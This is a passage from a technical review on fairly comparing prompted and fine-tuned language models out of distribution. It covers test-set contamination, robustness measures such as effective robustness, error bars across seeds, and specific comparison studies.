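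The team then tried a more realistic rate of duplication. From the MBPP results, they estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 examples, of which 500 were semantic duplicates of half of MuSR, four per item. After ten passes, these models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the other half than models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the gap came from the clean model getting worse during training. The rate is also realistic only for each individual item, because murder mysteries made up 5% of the training mix and Olmo 3's real data seem to contain none like these.

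### Which method contamination favours

If a team prompts and fine-tunes the same base model, both versions share any exposure to the test data from pretraining. That exposure can still bias a comparison between them, because fine-tuning can change how much the model benefits from it.

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, continued the pretraining of four small base models on 25 billion tokens. One run of each model used clean text, and the other had five copies of two test sets, MBPP and GSM8K (school maths problems), mixed in early. By the end of pretraining, the contaminated models had almost no advantage. They then fine-tuned all the models on the official training sets, which contained no test items. After both SFT and RL, the contaminated models scored 2 to 4 points higher than the clean ones in nearly every case. A team that had only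 a contaminated model would attribute those points to fine-tuning.

After SFT, the added advantage appeared only on the leaked benchmarks and not on GSMPlus, an altered version of GSM8K. After RL, some of it extended to benchmarks that had not leaked. Fine-tuning used the leaked benchmarks' own training sets, so it remains unclear whether fine-tuning on a different task would also bring out the leaked answers. The error bars also don't cover variation between training runs.

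Fine-tuning can also make a model forget test answers it memorised during pretraining. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with up to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, then fine-tuned them on the MATH training set. Fine-tuning lowered the test loss for models that had trained on fewer than ten copies, but raised it for models that had trained on more, which forgot memorised solutions. These models had at most 344 million parameters, so the ten-copy threshold may not hold for larger ones. Still, a fine-tuned model can score below its prompted counterpart because it has lost memorised answers, and a reader could easily mistake this for a loss of skill.

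Exposure in the fine-tuning data is simpler because it helps only the fine-tuned version. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) used 2,048 groups of new four-option tasks whose correct answers no model could work out. It trained two LoRA adapters per model on the answers to opposite halves, so that each served as the control for the other. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points from a chance level of about 25%, and by similar amounts on paraphrased tasks.

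Such leaks also happen by accident. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a logic test in which 175 of 450 items shared a 13-gram (a run of 13 consecutive words or tokens) with the fine-tuning data. The test and the training data came from the same pool, which the original check did not cover. Removing the shared items changed individual models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points, enough to reorder a ranking. The same mistake can favour the prompted version if a team picks its in-context examples from a pool that contains test items.

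If the prompted and fine-tuned versions have different base models, there is no control. For example, Yuan and colleagues compared T5 with text-davinci-003 and used SST as one of their OOD sets. Li and Flanigan got text-davinci-003 to write training examples for SST-2, a version of that dataset. This raises the suspicion that the model trained on SST-2 but doesn't prove it, because a capable model might write such examples without that training. The problem is milder when a team fine-tunes a base model but prompts its instruction-tuned version, which may have been trained on the test task during instruction tuning.

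### The available checks

Any team can search its own fine-tuning data, and with an open model it can search the pretraining data too. The usual method is to look for n-grams shared with the test. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports scanning all their training data for 8-grams from benchmarks and acknowledges that this will not find paraphrased or translated items. A search by vector similarity, with a language model as judge, finds more. It takes a lot of compute for a pretraining corpus but little for 5,000 complaints.

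Another option is to use items written after the model's training cutoff, though these can still resemble older ones. Anand (2026) notes in *How Much Is Left Matters* that similar versions of several problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, were online before the contest. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private medical benchmark built from published case reports, which the model may have trained on. New items can also leak before publication. Li and Flanigan suspect that one dataset reached OpenAI's training data because its creators had tested it on GPT-3 models. The shop should therefore avoid sending its test complaints to any service that trains on user submissions.

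Rewriting the test items can expose verbatim memorisation. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the MATH problems or changed their numbers, even their most contaminated models scored roughly zero. But the effect in Singh's experiment survived paraphrasing, so a stable score doesn't rule out contamination. A drop in score doesn't prove contamination either. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers". Accuracy fell by an average of 57% on the public benchmark MMLU, but also by 50% on an exam that had never been public, so most of the drop must have another cause, such as a harder question format. Using invented words in test items stops a model from relying on memorised facts, but the task itself may still be familiar.

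Statistical tests look for traces of exposure in the model's output or probabilities. In a completion test, the tester gives the model the start of a test item and checks whether the model reproduces the rest. A model can sometimes do this without having seen the item. Anand ran the test on seven models with 60 AIME problems. The 30 from 2026 were too recent for any of the models to have trained on, and the 30 from 2025 were too recent for four of them. Given 80% of a problem, the models completed 8.6% exactly (6.2% for the 2026 problems alone), often because only a stock ending such as "Find m+n" was left. Given 60% or less, they completed none exactly. The test can also miss exposure. Earlier researchers found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500, a subset of MATH, from the first 60%. A model fine-tuned from it completed only 2.6%. The fine-tuned model may have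 kept the benefit of the exposure and lost only the exact wording, though Anand stresses that this is unproven. In any case, a team should run the test on the base model as well as the fine-tuned one.

Membership inference uses the probabilities a model assigns to a text to guess whether the model was trained on it. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, tried several such methods on models whose exposure to the test items was known. For items that had appeared once in training, the methods ranked a seen item above an unseen one only 52 to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For items that had appeared 64 or 256 times, they were right at least 96% of the time. Another test compares the probability of a dataset in its published order with its probability in shuffled orders. *Excess Separability* (2026) explains that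 a clear preference for the published order is strong evidence that the model was trained on the dataset, but that the test can't detect paraphrases or items that entered the training data one at a time.

### Models with closed training data

Outsiders can't find out whether a closed model's training data included a test item, how many copies there were, or at which stage the model trained on them. A positive statistical test is some evidence of exposure, but a negative one is very weak evidence against it. Angulo and colleagues recommend publishing the contamination status next to each score, with "unknown" as an acceptable entry. Spiesberger and colleagues expect the largest closed corpora to contain more semantic duplicates than Olmo 3's, partly because developers now rephrase training text on purpose. This seems likely, though only the developers can check.

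Even proof that a model had seen the test items wouldn't show how many points that added to its score. Wei, Li and their co-authors propose that developers plant some test items in the training data at known rates, use them to calibrate a detector, and then correct the inflated scores. Outsiders can't do this for a closed model. If the shop wants to compare a prompted closed model with a fine-tuned open one, its own unpublished complaints from the next quarter are much better evidence than any public dataset.

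## Turning scores into a measure of generalisation

Suppose the online shop's fine-tuned model labels 90% of the control complaints and 76% of the phone transcripts correctly, while a zero-shot model scores 75% and 70%. The fine-tuned model has the higher raw OOD score, but the zero-shot model has the smaller drop from ID to OOD, 5 points against 14. Which model generalises better therefore depends on the measure. A third measure compares the OOD score with that of a model trained on the target data, and a fourth compares it with the score predicted from the model's own ID performance.

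### Source drop and target drop

A drop of 14 points doesn't show how much harm the shift did. Phone transcripts may simply be harder to label than web forms, even for a model trained on them. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, separated the two effects. They write SS for the score of a model trained and tested on the source domain (here, web forms), TT for one trained and tested on the target domain (phone calls), and ST for one trained on the source and tested on the target. They then define a source drop and a target drop:

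$$SD = SS - ST, \qquad TD = TT - ST, \qquad SD = TD + (SS - TT)$$

The term in brackets is the difference in difficulty between the domains. Suppose the shop also fine-tunes a model on the same number of labelled transcripts, and it scores 82% on the phone test. Then 8 of the 14 points reflect harder inputs, and 6 reflect training on the wrong kind of text. Seegmiller and Preum used the model they trained on the target group's prompts as the same kind of reference.

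A zero-shot model has no source data, so its ST and TT are the same score and its target drop is zero by definition. The 5-point drop in its score on the transcripts shows only that they are harder for it.

Calderon and colleagues illustrate the two drops with three invented domains, A, B and C. A model trained and tested in the same domain scores 90 in A, 80 in B and 70 in C.

| Trained on → tested on | Score | Source drop | Target drop | Their name for the case |
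|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 75 | 15 | 5 | Classic |
| A → C | 75 | 15 | −5 | Observed |
| C → A | 80 | −10 | 10 | Unobserved |
| B → A | 95 | −15 | −5 | No challenge |

The first two shifts have the same source drop, but in the second the model outscores one trained on C. In the third, the score rises by 10 points, so a team would probably not notice a problem, even though training on A would have added another 10. The last case could arise if a model trained on graduate-level mathematics were tested on elementary mathematics.

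The source drop and the target drop each average 2.5 points over all six shifts between these domains. Over the three shifts to a harder domain, the source drop averages 15 points and the target drop less than 2. Challenge sets are hard by design, so a study that reports only the source drop on them will tend to exaggerate the effect of the shift. If the shop has only a few transcripts to train on, the reference model will be weak and the target drop will look too small.

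The team's benchmark covered seven tasks, each with five or six domains that differed mainly in topic. They tested 12 fine-tuned models of at most 737 million parameters and 9 prompted models, most of them much larger, on more than 14,000 shifts in all. The average drop for the large fine-tuned models ranged from zero on question generation to 24 points on aspect-based sentiment analysis, which rates each feature a review mentions. On five of the seven tasks, the difference in difficulty accounted for at least 75% of the variation in the fine-tuned models' source drops, so a large source drop on those tasks mainly reflected a harder target domain.

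The team used three domains per task and gave each prompted model four solved examples from the source domain. Prompted models' scores usually dropped less on new domains. On aspect-based sentiment, the best fine-tuned model fell from 74.4 to 47.2, and GPT-4 fell from 51.0 to 47.9. Judged by the drop, GPT-4 was far more robust, but the two models' scores on new domains were less than a point apart. Across all tasks, GPT-4 scored higher than the best fine-tuned model on new domains in three and lower in four. The fine-tuned and prompted models were built on different base models, all now old, so these scores are mostly of historical interest.

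### Effective robustness

The fourth measure starts from the observation that models with higher ID scores usually have higher OOD scores too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image classifiers and found that accuracy on the standard test set predicted accuracy on several new sets very well. They therefore asked whether a model does better than this trend predicts, and called the difference effective robustness:

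$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{OOD}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{ID}(f)), \qquad \beta(x) = \mathrm{expit}(w\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + b)$$

Here logit(x) = ln(x/(1−x)), and its inverse, expit(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)), turns the result back into an accuracy. Researchers find w and b by converting the ID and OOD accuracies of a set of baseline models to logits and fitting a straight line.

The logit scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99%, which halves the number of errors, counts for far more than a rise from 50% to 51%. It also keeps the predicted accuracy from going above 100%. The main reason for using it, though, is that the line fits better. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that on two image test sets the line explained 98% of the variation between models on the ordinary scale and almost all of it on the logit scale. The improvement is easiest to see when the models'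 accuracies span a wide range.

Suppose the shop's baseline models follow the trend logit(OOD) = 0.9 logit(ID) − 0.8. The predictions for its two models are:

$$\text{Fine-tuned: } 0.9 \times \mathrm{logit}(0.90) - 0.8 = 0.9 \times 2.20 - 0.8 = 1.18, \quad \mathrm{expit}(1.18) \approx 76\%$$

$$\text{Zero-shot: } 0.9 \times \mathrm{logit}(0.75) - 0.8 = 0.9 \times 1.10 - 0.8 = 0.19, \quad \mathrm{expit}(0.19) \approx 55\%$$

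The fine-tuned model scores 76% on the transcripts, exactly on the trend, so its effective robustness is zero. The zero-shot model scores 70%, 15 points above its prediction, so its effective robustness is 15 points, even though it scores 6 points lower than the fine-tuned model.

Taori and colleagues anticipated this problem and proposed a second measure, relative robustness, which is how much an intervention changes the raw OOD score. Effective and relative robustness can have opposite signs. On a test of consistency across video frames, models trained to resist adversarial images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but among models with the common ResNet50 design, this training lowered accuracy on the shifted test by an average of 8.5 points. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) likewise describes an ideal model as having both high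 effective robustness and high OOD accuracy.

Effective robustness also depends on which models are used as the baseline. Awadalla and colleagues fitted their trend to fully fine-tuned question-answering models, so the effective robustness of those models averages about zero by construction. The shop could get its baselines by fine-tuning several base models on different fractions of its 5,000 complaints, which would give them a wider range of accuracies.

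A more serious problem is that the zero-shot model never trained on web-form complaints. As Shi and colleagues found with image models, this alone can lower a model's ID score and inflate its effective robustness. Their remedy is to predict OOD accuracy from two ID test sets, one for each group's training data, which turns the line into a plane:

$$\beta(x, y) = \mathrm{expit}(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b)$$

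For models trained on LAION, a large collection of captioned images, this reduced average effective robustness from 6.0 points to zero. The shop can't easily do the same, because it would need a test set that represents the zero-shot model's training data. Some of the 15 points may therefore reflect the choice of ID test rather than real resistance to the shift.

Sometimes there is no useful trend between ID and OOD accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data, combined with irrelevant input features, can make OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rises. Yuan and colleagues saw such a decline on AdvCivil. A team should therefore plot its baseline models and check the fit before it calculates effective robustness, because the measure means little if the points are widely scattered.

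### Which measure to use

| Measure | Fine-tuned | Zero-shot | Practical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw OOD score | 76% | 70% | Which model should label the phone calls? |
| ID-to-OOD drop | 14 points | 5 points | How far below its web-form score will a model fall on phone calls? |
| Target drop | 6 points | 0, by definition | How much would training on transcripts help? |
| Effective robustness | 0 points | 15 points | Is the OOD score higher than the ID score predicts? |

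If the shop has to choose between these two models for phone calls, it should compare their raw OOD scores, and perhaps their costs. The drop is useful for planning, such as estimating how many calls staff will have to relabel. The target drop helps the shop decide whether to pay for labelled transcripts.

Effective robustness is more useful to someone developing a method than to someone choosing a finished model. If a newer zero-shot model scored 85% on web forms and stayed as far above the trend on the logit scale as the current one, it would score about 81% on the transcripts and beat the fine-tuned model. The shop would have to test whether the newer model does stay that far above the trend.

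### Results on one test set and on another

All four measures depend on the choice of OOD test. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that does well on one OOD set also does well on others. They used four sizes of Meta's OPT, the largest with 30 billion parameters, and three of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2, the largest with 32 billion. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 32, 64 or 128 examples from either SNLI or MNLI, then tested it on eight inference datasets, counting the seven it had not trained on as OOD. They removed all neutral pairs, so the model had to answer only "Yes" or "No" and guessing would give 50%.

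The team trained each model three times per setting and reported scores from the checkpoint with the best ID score. The averages for the two largest models, trained on 128 SNLI examples, were:

| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail (science exam questions) | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
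| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT 30B appears to generalise well if it is tested only on MNLI, but appears to have learned nothing transferable if it is tested only on PAWS. Increasing the number of SNLI training examples from 32 to 128 raised its MNLI score from 62.5% to 86.0%, while its PAWS score stayed within about 3 points of chance. The ranking of the two models also depends on the test, as OPT is 16 points better on SciTail and 20 points worse on PAWS.

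Scores on two OOD sets may rise together during training simply because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this common cause, Boglioni and colleagues calculated partial correlations. They first scored many checkpoints from a fine-tuning run on the ID set and on every OOD set. For each OOD set, they then fitted a curve that predicts the OOD score from the ID score. Subtracting the prediction from the actual score leaves a residual, which is positive when a checkpoint does better on that set than its ID score suggests. Finally, they correlated the residuals of one OOD set with those of another:

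$$e_t^{d} = s_t^{d} - f^{d}(s_t^{ID}), \qquad \rho^{d_1,d_2} = \mathrm{corr}(e^{d_1}, e^{d_2})$$

Here s is a score, t is the checkpoint, d is the OOD set and f is the fitted curve. The residual works like effective robustness, but with a trend fitted to checkpoints of one model instead of to many different models. Four invented checkpoints, with a straight line as the curve, show why the adjustment matters:

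| ID score | MNLI: actual, predicted | Residual | HANS: actual, predicted | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 62, 60 | +2 | 47, 50 | −3 |
| 76 | 64, 66 | −2 | 58, 53 | +5 |
| 82 | 70, 72 | −2 | 55, 56 | −1 |
| 88 | 80, 78 | +2 | 58, 59 | −1 |

The raw MNLI and HANS scores have a correlation of 0.59, which suggests that progress on one set comes with progress on the other. After accounting for the ID score, however, the residuals have a correlation of −0.67, so checkpoints that do better on MNLI than their ID score predicts tend to do worse than predicted on HANS.

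The real data showed no stable pattern. Two OOD sets could have a positive partial correlation in one model and a negative one in another. The correlations weren't consistently stronger in larger models, and training on SNLI rather than MNLI made little difference.

Noise may explain some of this disorder. OLMo2 32B, trained on 128 MNLI examples, averaged 81.8% on SNLI with a spread of 24.8 points across three runs. Neighbouring checkpoints also resemble each other, so a run provides less information than the same number of independent measurements would. The study covers one task, three runs per setting, models of up to 32 billion parameters and very small training sets. It tests no prompted models, and its contamination checks were mostly inconclusive. Still, the large differences in the raw scores justify testing on several OOD sets and reporting each one separately.

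### Sampling error and repeated training

Even on a single test set, a score would change somewhat if the team had drawn different items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, a measure of this uncertainty, for items that are simply right or wrong:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here p is the score and n the number of items. For a score of 80%, the standard error is 5.7 points with 50 items and 1.3 points with 1,000. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the margin for an approximate 95% interval, which is 80% ± 11 points for the 50-item set.

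To compare two models, the team needs the standard error of the difference between their scores. If both answer the same items, they will probably fail on many of the same ones, and taking this into account makes the comparison more precise:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,\mathrm{corr}(s_A, s_B)}$$

The shop has 600 phone transcripts. If the correlation between the two models' item scores is 0.5, the 6-point gap between 76% and 70% has a standard error of 1.8 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 50 transcripts, the standard error would be 6.3 points, and a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

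These formulas assume that the items are independent. The shop's new-wording set pairs each of 400 complaints with three instructions, so its 1,200 answers are not independent. Miller calls groups of related items clusters and found that ignoring them can make the standard error three times too small.

Running the same test again doesn't measure the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right. Even if each model gives identical answers every time, another 100 questions could easily reverse their ranking.

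Fine-tuning adds a different kind of variation, because each random seed produces a different model from the same data. The seed is a number that determines, among other things, the order of the training examples. Models that differ only in their seed can score similarly on ID tests and very differently on OOD tests. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MNLI pairs. On HANS items that swap subject and object ("The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor"), their scores ranged from 0% to 66%.

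ID scores can also be unstable. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), the variance over five seeds corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4 points on RTE but only 0.3 points on a large set of paired Quora questions.

More test items can't reduce variation between training runs. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recognition model with six seeds. Its word error rate varied by 0.04 points on the ID test and by 8.57 points on recordings from another source, and the seed with the best ID result had the worst OOD result. They also compared error rates between accent groups. Enlarging the accent test from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings made the sampling interval nine times narrower but hardly changed the variation between seeds.

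The shop should therefore report the two kinds of variation separately. Suppose five fine-tuning runs score 71%, 74%, 76%, 79% and 80% on the 600 transcripts. The mean is 76%, the standard deviation between runs is 3.7 points, and the sampling standard error of a typical run is 1.7 points. Treating the results as 3,000 independent answers would give a standard error of 0.8 points, which is far too small. More transcripts would reduce the sampling error, and more training runs would make the average over seeds more precise, though this can take many runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimates that confirming its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds for each method, and an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

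Neither error bar should include differences between test sets. In the SNLI experiment, OPT 30B averages 64% over its seven OOD sets, but the gap between its 86.0% on MNLI and 49.7% on PAWS shows how differently it handles two kinds of shift.

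## Comparing the two methods on equal terms

The online shop's fine-tuned model beat its zero-shot model by 6 points on the phone transcripts. If the shop fine-tuned a small open model and prompted a large closed one, the gap is a good reason to use the fine-tuned model for phone calls, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning is the better method, because the models also differ in size, pretraining and the number of labelled complaints they learned from. A better instruction or a few solved examples in the prompt might have closed the gap.

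Many published comparisons have the same problem. Two of the best known, from 2022 and 2023, reached nearly opposite conclusions. The models they tested are now obsolete, but their designs still show what a fair comparison needs.

### Two studies with opposite conclusions

Awadalla and colleagues found that zero-shot and in-context models had higher effective robustness on question answering than fully fine-tuned models. One exception was SearchQA, a set of quiz-show questions with passages from web searches, where only the largest prompted models kept this advantage.

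The team also fine-tuned two GPT models of more than a billion parameters on between 16 and 1,024 SQuAD examples. With more examples, the models' ID scores improved and their effective robustness fell. A model's effective robustness can fall even while its raw OOD score rises. Suppose a model's ID score rises from 50% to 75% and its OOD score rises from 48% to 65%. If the trend for fully fine-tuned models predicts OOD scores of 40% and 62% at those ID scores, the model's effective robustness drops from 8 points to 3, even though its OOD score has risen by 17 points.

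Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, objected that such studies compare large prompted models with small fine-tuned ones. They note that Awadalla's team fine-tuned models of up to only 1.5 billion parameters but prompted models of up to 175 billion. Mosbach's team tested both methods on seven sizes of OPT, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. They gave each method 16 examples and repeated each run with ten different sets of examples. For inference, the examples came from MNLI or RTE, and the OOD test was the word-overlap part of HANS. For paraphrase detection, the examples came from Quora question pairs, and the OOD test was the Quora part of PAWS.

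Mosbach's team used pattern-based fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning for classification adds an output layer with random weights, which has to learn from the examples what each output means. Pattern-based fine-tuning keeps the model's original output layer and phrases the task so that the next word is the label. The team put a question mark after each sentence pair and trained the model to continue with "Yes" for entailment and "No" otherwise. The prompted models used the same two words. For both methods, the team counted whichever of the two words had the higher probability as the answer, so neither method could lose points for answering in the wrong format.

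The table shows fine-tuning's average lead over in-context learning on HANS, in percentage points, for models of the same size. The team chose each fine-tuned checkpoint by its in-distribution score.

| Model size | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | +2 | +1 |
| 2.7 billion | +3 | +1 |
| 6.7 billion | +12 | +9 |
| 13 billion | +11 | +8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

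For the two smallest models, the methods were within about a point of each other. The full results pair every prompted size with every fine-tuned size, and a researcher could support either method by choosing which pair to report. With RTE examples, the 30-billion-parameter prompted model beat the 125-million fine-tuned one by 11 points, while the 13-billion fine-tuned model beat the 125-million prompted one by 14.

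The team tested each difference with Welch's t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the spread of the runs behind them. With 49 tests per dataset and the usual 5% threshold, two or three would come out significant by chance even if the methods were equally good. The consistent pattern at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters is therefore more convincing than any single result. A non-significant result from ten runs doesn't show that the methods are equal.

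Fine-tuning's large leads are also partly explained by how poorly the smaller prompted models did. With RTE examples, the five smallest prompted models all trail any given fine-tuned model by the same margin, which suggests that all five scored about the same on HANS, presumably close to guessing. The fine-tuned model with 6.7 billion parameters therefore beat a prompted model that had hardly learned the task. At 30 billion parameters, where in-context learning began to work, the lead disappeared. The comparison was somewhat more favorable to fine-tuning with Pythia, another family of open models. With RTE examples, fine-tuning led by 8 points at 6.9 billion parameters and by 6 at 12 billion, though the methods tied at 2.8 billion.

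Both methods nearly failed at paraphrase detection. Only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models beat the majority baseline on ordinary Quora pairs, and most of the prompted models scored below it. If neither method has learned the task, their scores on PAWS can't show which one generalises better. The same problem can arise when only one method fails. In *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (Raja and Vats, 2025), fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 classified 82 to 87% of film reviews correctly, while prompted versions classified 49 to 54% correctly, which is close to chance with two possible labels. This shows only that these models were too weak to learn from a prompt. A team should check that both methods clearly beat a trivial baseline on ID data before it interprets any OOD result.

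The two larger studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Awadalla's team judged robustness relative to ID performance, while Mosbach's team compared raw OOD scores. Most of the fine-tuned models in Awadalla's study had a new output layer and had trained on all of SQuAD. The team also fine-tuned models on a few examples to write out the answer, which is close to pattern-based fine-tuning, and these models were more robust than other fine-tuned ones. So both studies suggest that light fine-tuning through the model's original output layer can generalise fairly well.

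Ghosh and colleagues criticise both studies and set three conditions for a fair comparison: a precisely defined task, equal resources, and a metric that means the same thing for both methods. They fault Awadalla's team for fine-tuning for only two to five passes, but that number is common for a dataset as large as SQuAD, so it probably matters less than the difference in model size. They also argue that the raw scores in the study by Mosbach's team are not comparable between methods. This criticism is partly valid even when the model only chooses between two words. A prompted model that favours "Yes" for every pair can score 50% even if it gives "Yes" a higher probability on the pairs where that answer is correct. A measure of ranking, such as the chance that a random entailed pair gets a higher "Yes" probability than a random non-entailed one, would detect what the model has learned.

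The choice of base model can also decide the result. In Ghosh's experiments with artificial languages, the best and worst model families differed by 5 points out of 100 in average score after fine-tuning, and by 19 points with in-context learning. Llama-2-7B did well at in-context learning, while the newer Llama-3.1-8B did poorly. A comparison on one base model may therefore not hold for another, even one of the same size.

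### Choosing a checkpoint

A fine-tuning run produces many checkpoints, and the rule for choosing one can change the conclusion. Mosbach's team compared choosing the checkpoint with the best ID score, the last checkpoint, and the checkpoint with the best OOD score. Only the largest models did well on HANS when checkpoints were chosen by ID score, but smaller models also did well when they were chosen by OOD score. For example, under the OOD rule, 7 of 10 runs of the 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on RTE scored at least as high OOD as ID. The last checkpoint often did well after training on RTE but usually did badly after training on MNLI.

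The paper concludes that fine-tuning beats in-context learning OOD for the 30-billion model. Its main plots, which show the models with the best OOD scores, may support this, but the table above does not. Selecting by OOD test score uses information that a team wouldn't have in practice, and it inflates the result by favoring checkpoints that scored well by chance. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the test has 400 items. Each score has a standard error of 2.3 points, so if the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 74% on average. The real inflation is smaller because checkpoints from the same run share many mistakes, but it adds to any real difference between checkpoints. A prompted model with a single fixed prompt gets no benefit from selection.

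A small, separate set of OOD examples avoids this problem. Mosbach's team scored checkpoints of a 13-billion-parameter OPT model on 50 random HANS examples and on the full test set, and the scores correlated at 0.99. Fifty examples were enough to separate the checkpoints that generalised well from those that didn't.

This worked because accuracy on HANS changed greatly during training, and because template-built items resemble one another. With 50 examples, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 6 points, which is precise enough to tell a checkpoint at 55% from one at 90%, but not one at 74% from one at 78%. Accuracy on 50 examples of one shift is also weak evidence of accuracy on others, since a checkpoint that does unusually well on one OOD set may do badly on another.

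Both methods should also get the same labelled OOD examples. If the shop uses 50 phone transcripts to choose a fine-tuned checkpoint, it should use the same 50 to choose the prompted model's instruction, or put some of them in the prompt as solved examples. It should then test both models on the other 550.

### Results with recent models

Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, ran a comparison much like the shop's. The models labelled social-media posts from ten datasets in five languages as joy, sadness, anger or fear. The team compared GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model given an instruction with no solved examples, with two small classifiers, tabularisai and XLM-EMO, which other developers had already trained to recognise emotions. The team fine-tuned each classifier on one dataset at a time and tested it on all ten.

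The scores are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each emotion equal weight. XLM-EMO's training data included two of the datasets, so the team left those two out of the model's results.

| Model | Average on 10 datasets | Average on 8 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, zero-shot | 0.706 | 0.680 |
| tabularisai, fine-tuned on the same dataset | 0.717 | 0.694 |
| tabularisai, fine-tuned on another dataset | 0.553 | 0.536 |
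| tabularisai, as published | 0.525 | 0.502 |
| XLM-EMO, fine-tuned on the same dataset | – | 0.690 |
| XLM-EMO, fine-tuned on another dataset | – | 0.596 |
| XLM-EMO, as published | – | 0.616 |

Zero-shot GPT-6 Luna scored 15 points higher than tabularisai and 8 points higher than XLM-EMO when the classifiers had trained on a different dataset from the one used for testing (a point is 0.01). When they had trained on the same dataset, it came within about a point of both, but the results varied widely. GPT-6 Luna beat tabularisai by 14 points on a set of German Reddit posts and trailed it by 21 on GoEmotions, by far the largest dataset. The team's 95% prediction interval for a new dataset runs from 24 points behind to 21 ahead, so the near-tie doesn't reliably predict the result on any particular dataset.

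This experiment compares different models, so it can't show whether prompting or fine-tuning is the better method. GPT-6 Luna was already 18 points ahead of tabularisai and 6 points ahead of XLM-EMO before the team fine-tuned either. Fine-tuning on another dataset then raised tabularisai's score by about 3 points and lowered XLM-EMO's by 2. GPT-6 Luna's lead therefore comes mostly from being a stronger model. The result is still useful for choosing between these systems without labelled data from the target source. However, the datasets are public, and OpenAI doesn't disclose whether GPT-6 Luna was trained on them.

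Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, come much closer to comparing methods, because they tested the same models before and after fine-tuning. The models were two sizes of Latxa, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 adapted to Basque. They graded other models' answers from 1 to 5 using a rubric. The training data came from a collection of 100,000 graded answers. The ID test, RECON, was built by the same procedure as the training data, with answers that GPT-4o wrote to match each grade. The OOD test, FLASK, used grades from human annotators. The table shows the correlation between the models' grades and the reference grades in English, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

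| Model | RECON (ID), zero-shot | RECON, fine-tuned | FLASK (OOD), zero-shot | FLASK, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latxa 8B | 0.526 | 0.841 | 0.301 | 0.393 |
| Latxa 70B | 0.803 | 0.900 | 0.594 | 0.440 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.844 | – | 0.684 | – |

Fine-tuning helped both models on the ID test. On the OOD test it helped the small model and harmed the 70B model, and the same happened in Spanish and Basque. The size of the harm is uncertain because another table in the paper gives a different zero-shot score on FLASK for the 70B model, 0.524. Zubiaga and colleagues suggest that the small model needed the extra training because it lacked knowledge about grading, while the large one was already good at it. The small model's correlation with human grades rose, but its average squared error grew from 3.16 to 3.84, so it ranked answers better while its actual grades were further off.

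The prompted models received no solved examples, while the fine-tuned ones trained on the whole collection in three languages. So the experiment shows whether it was worth training these models on a large related dataset, but not which method makes better use of the same examples. A team that could use GPT-5.2 would have had the best OOD grades without any fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can also outperform prompting when the grading rule changes. *When Rubrics Change* (2026) tests Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on essay scoring across different rubrics. The fine-tuned and zero-shot versions had similar accuracy, but the fine-tuned one did much better on F1 and on agreement with human graders. The zero-shot version gave most essays one of a few common grades. The best fine-tuned model performed about as well as a prompted GPT-5-mini.

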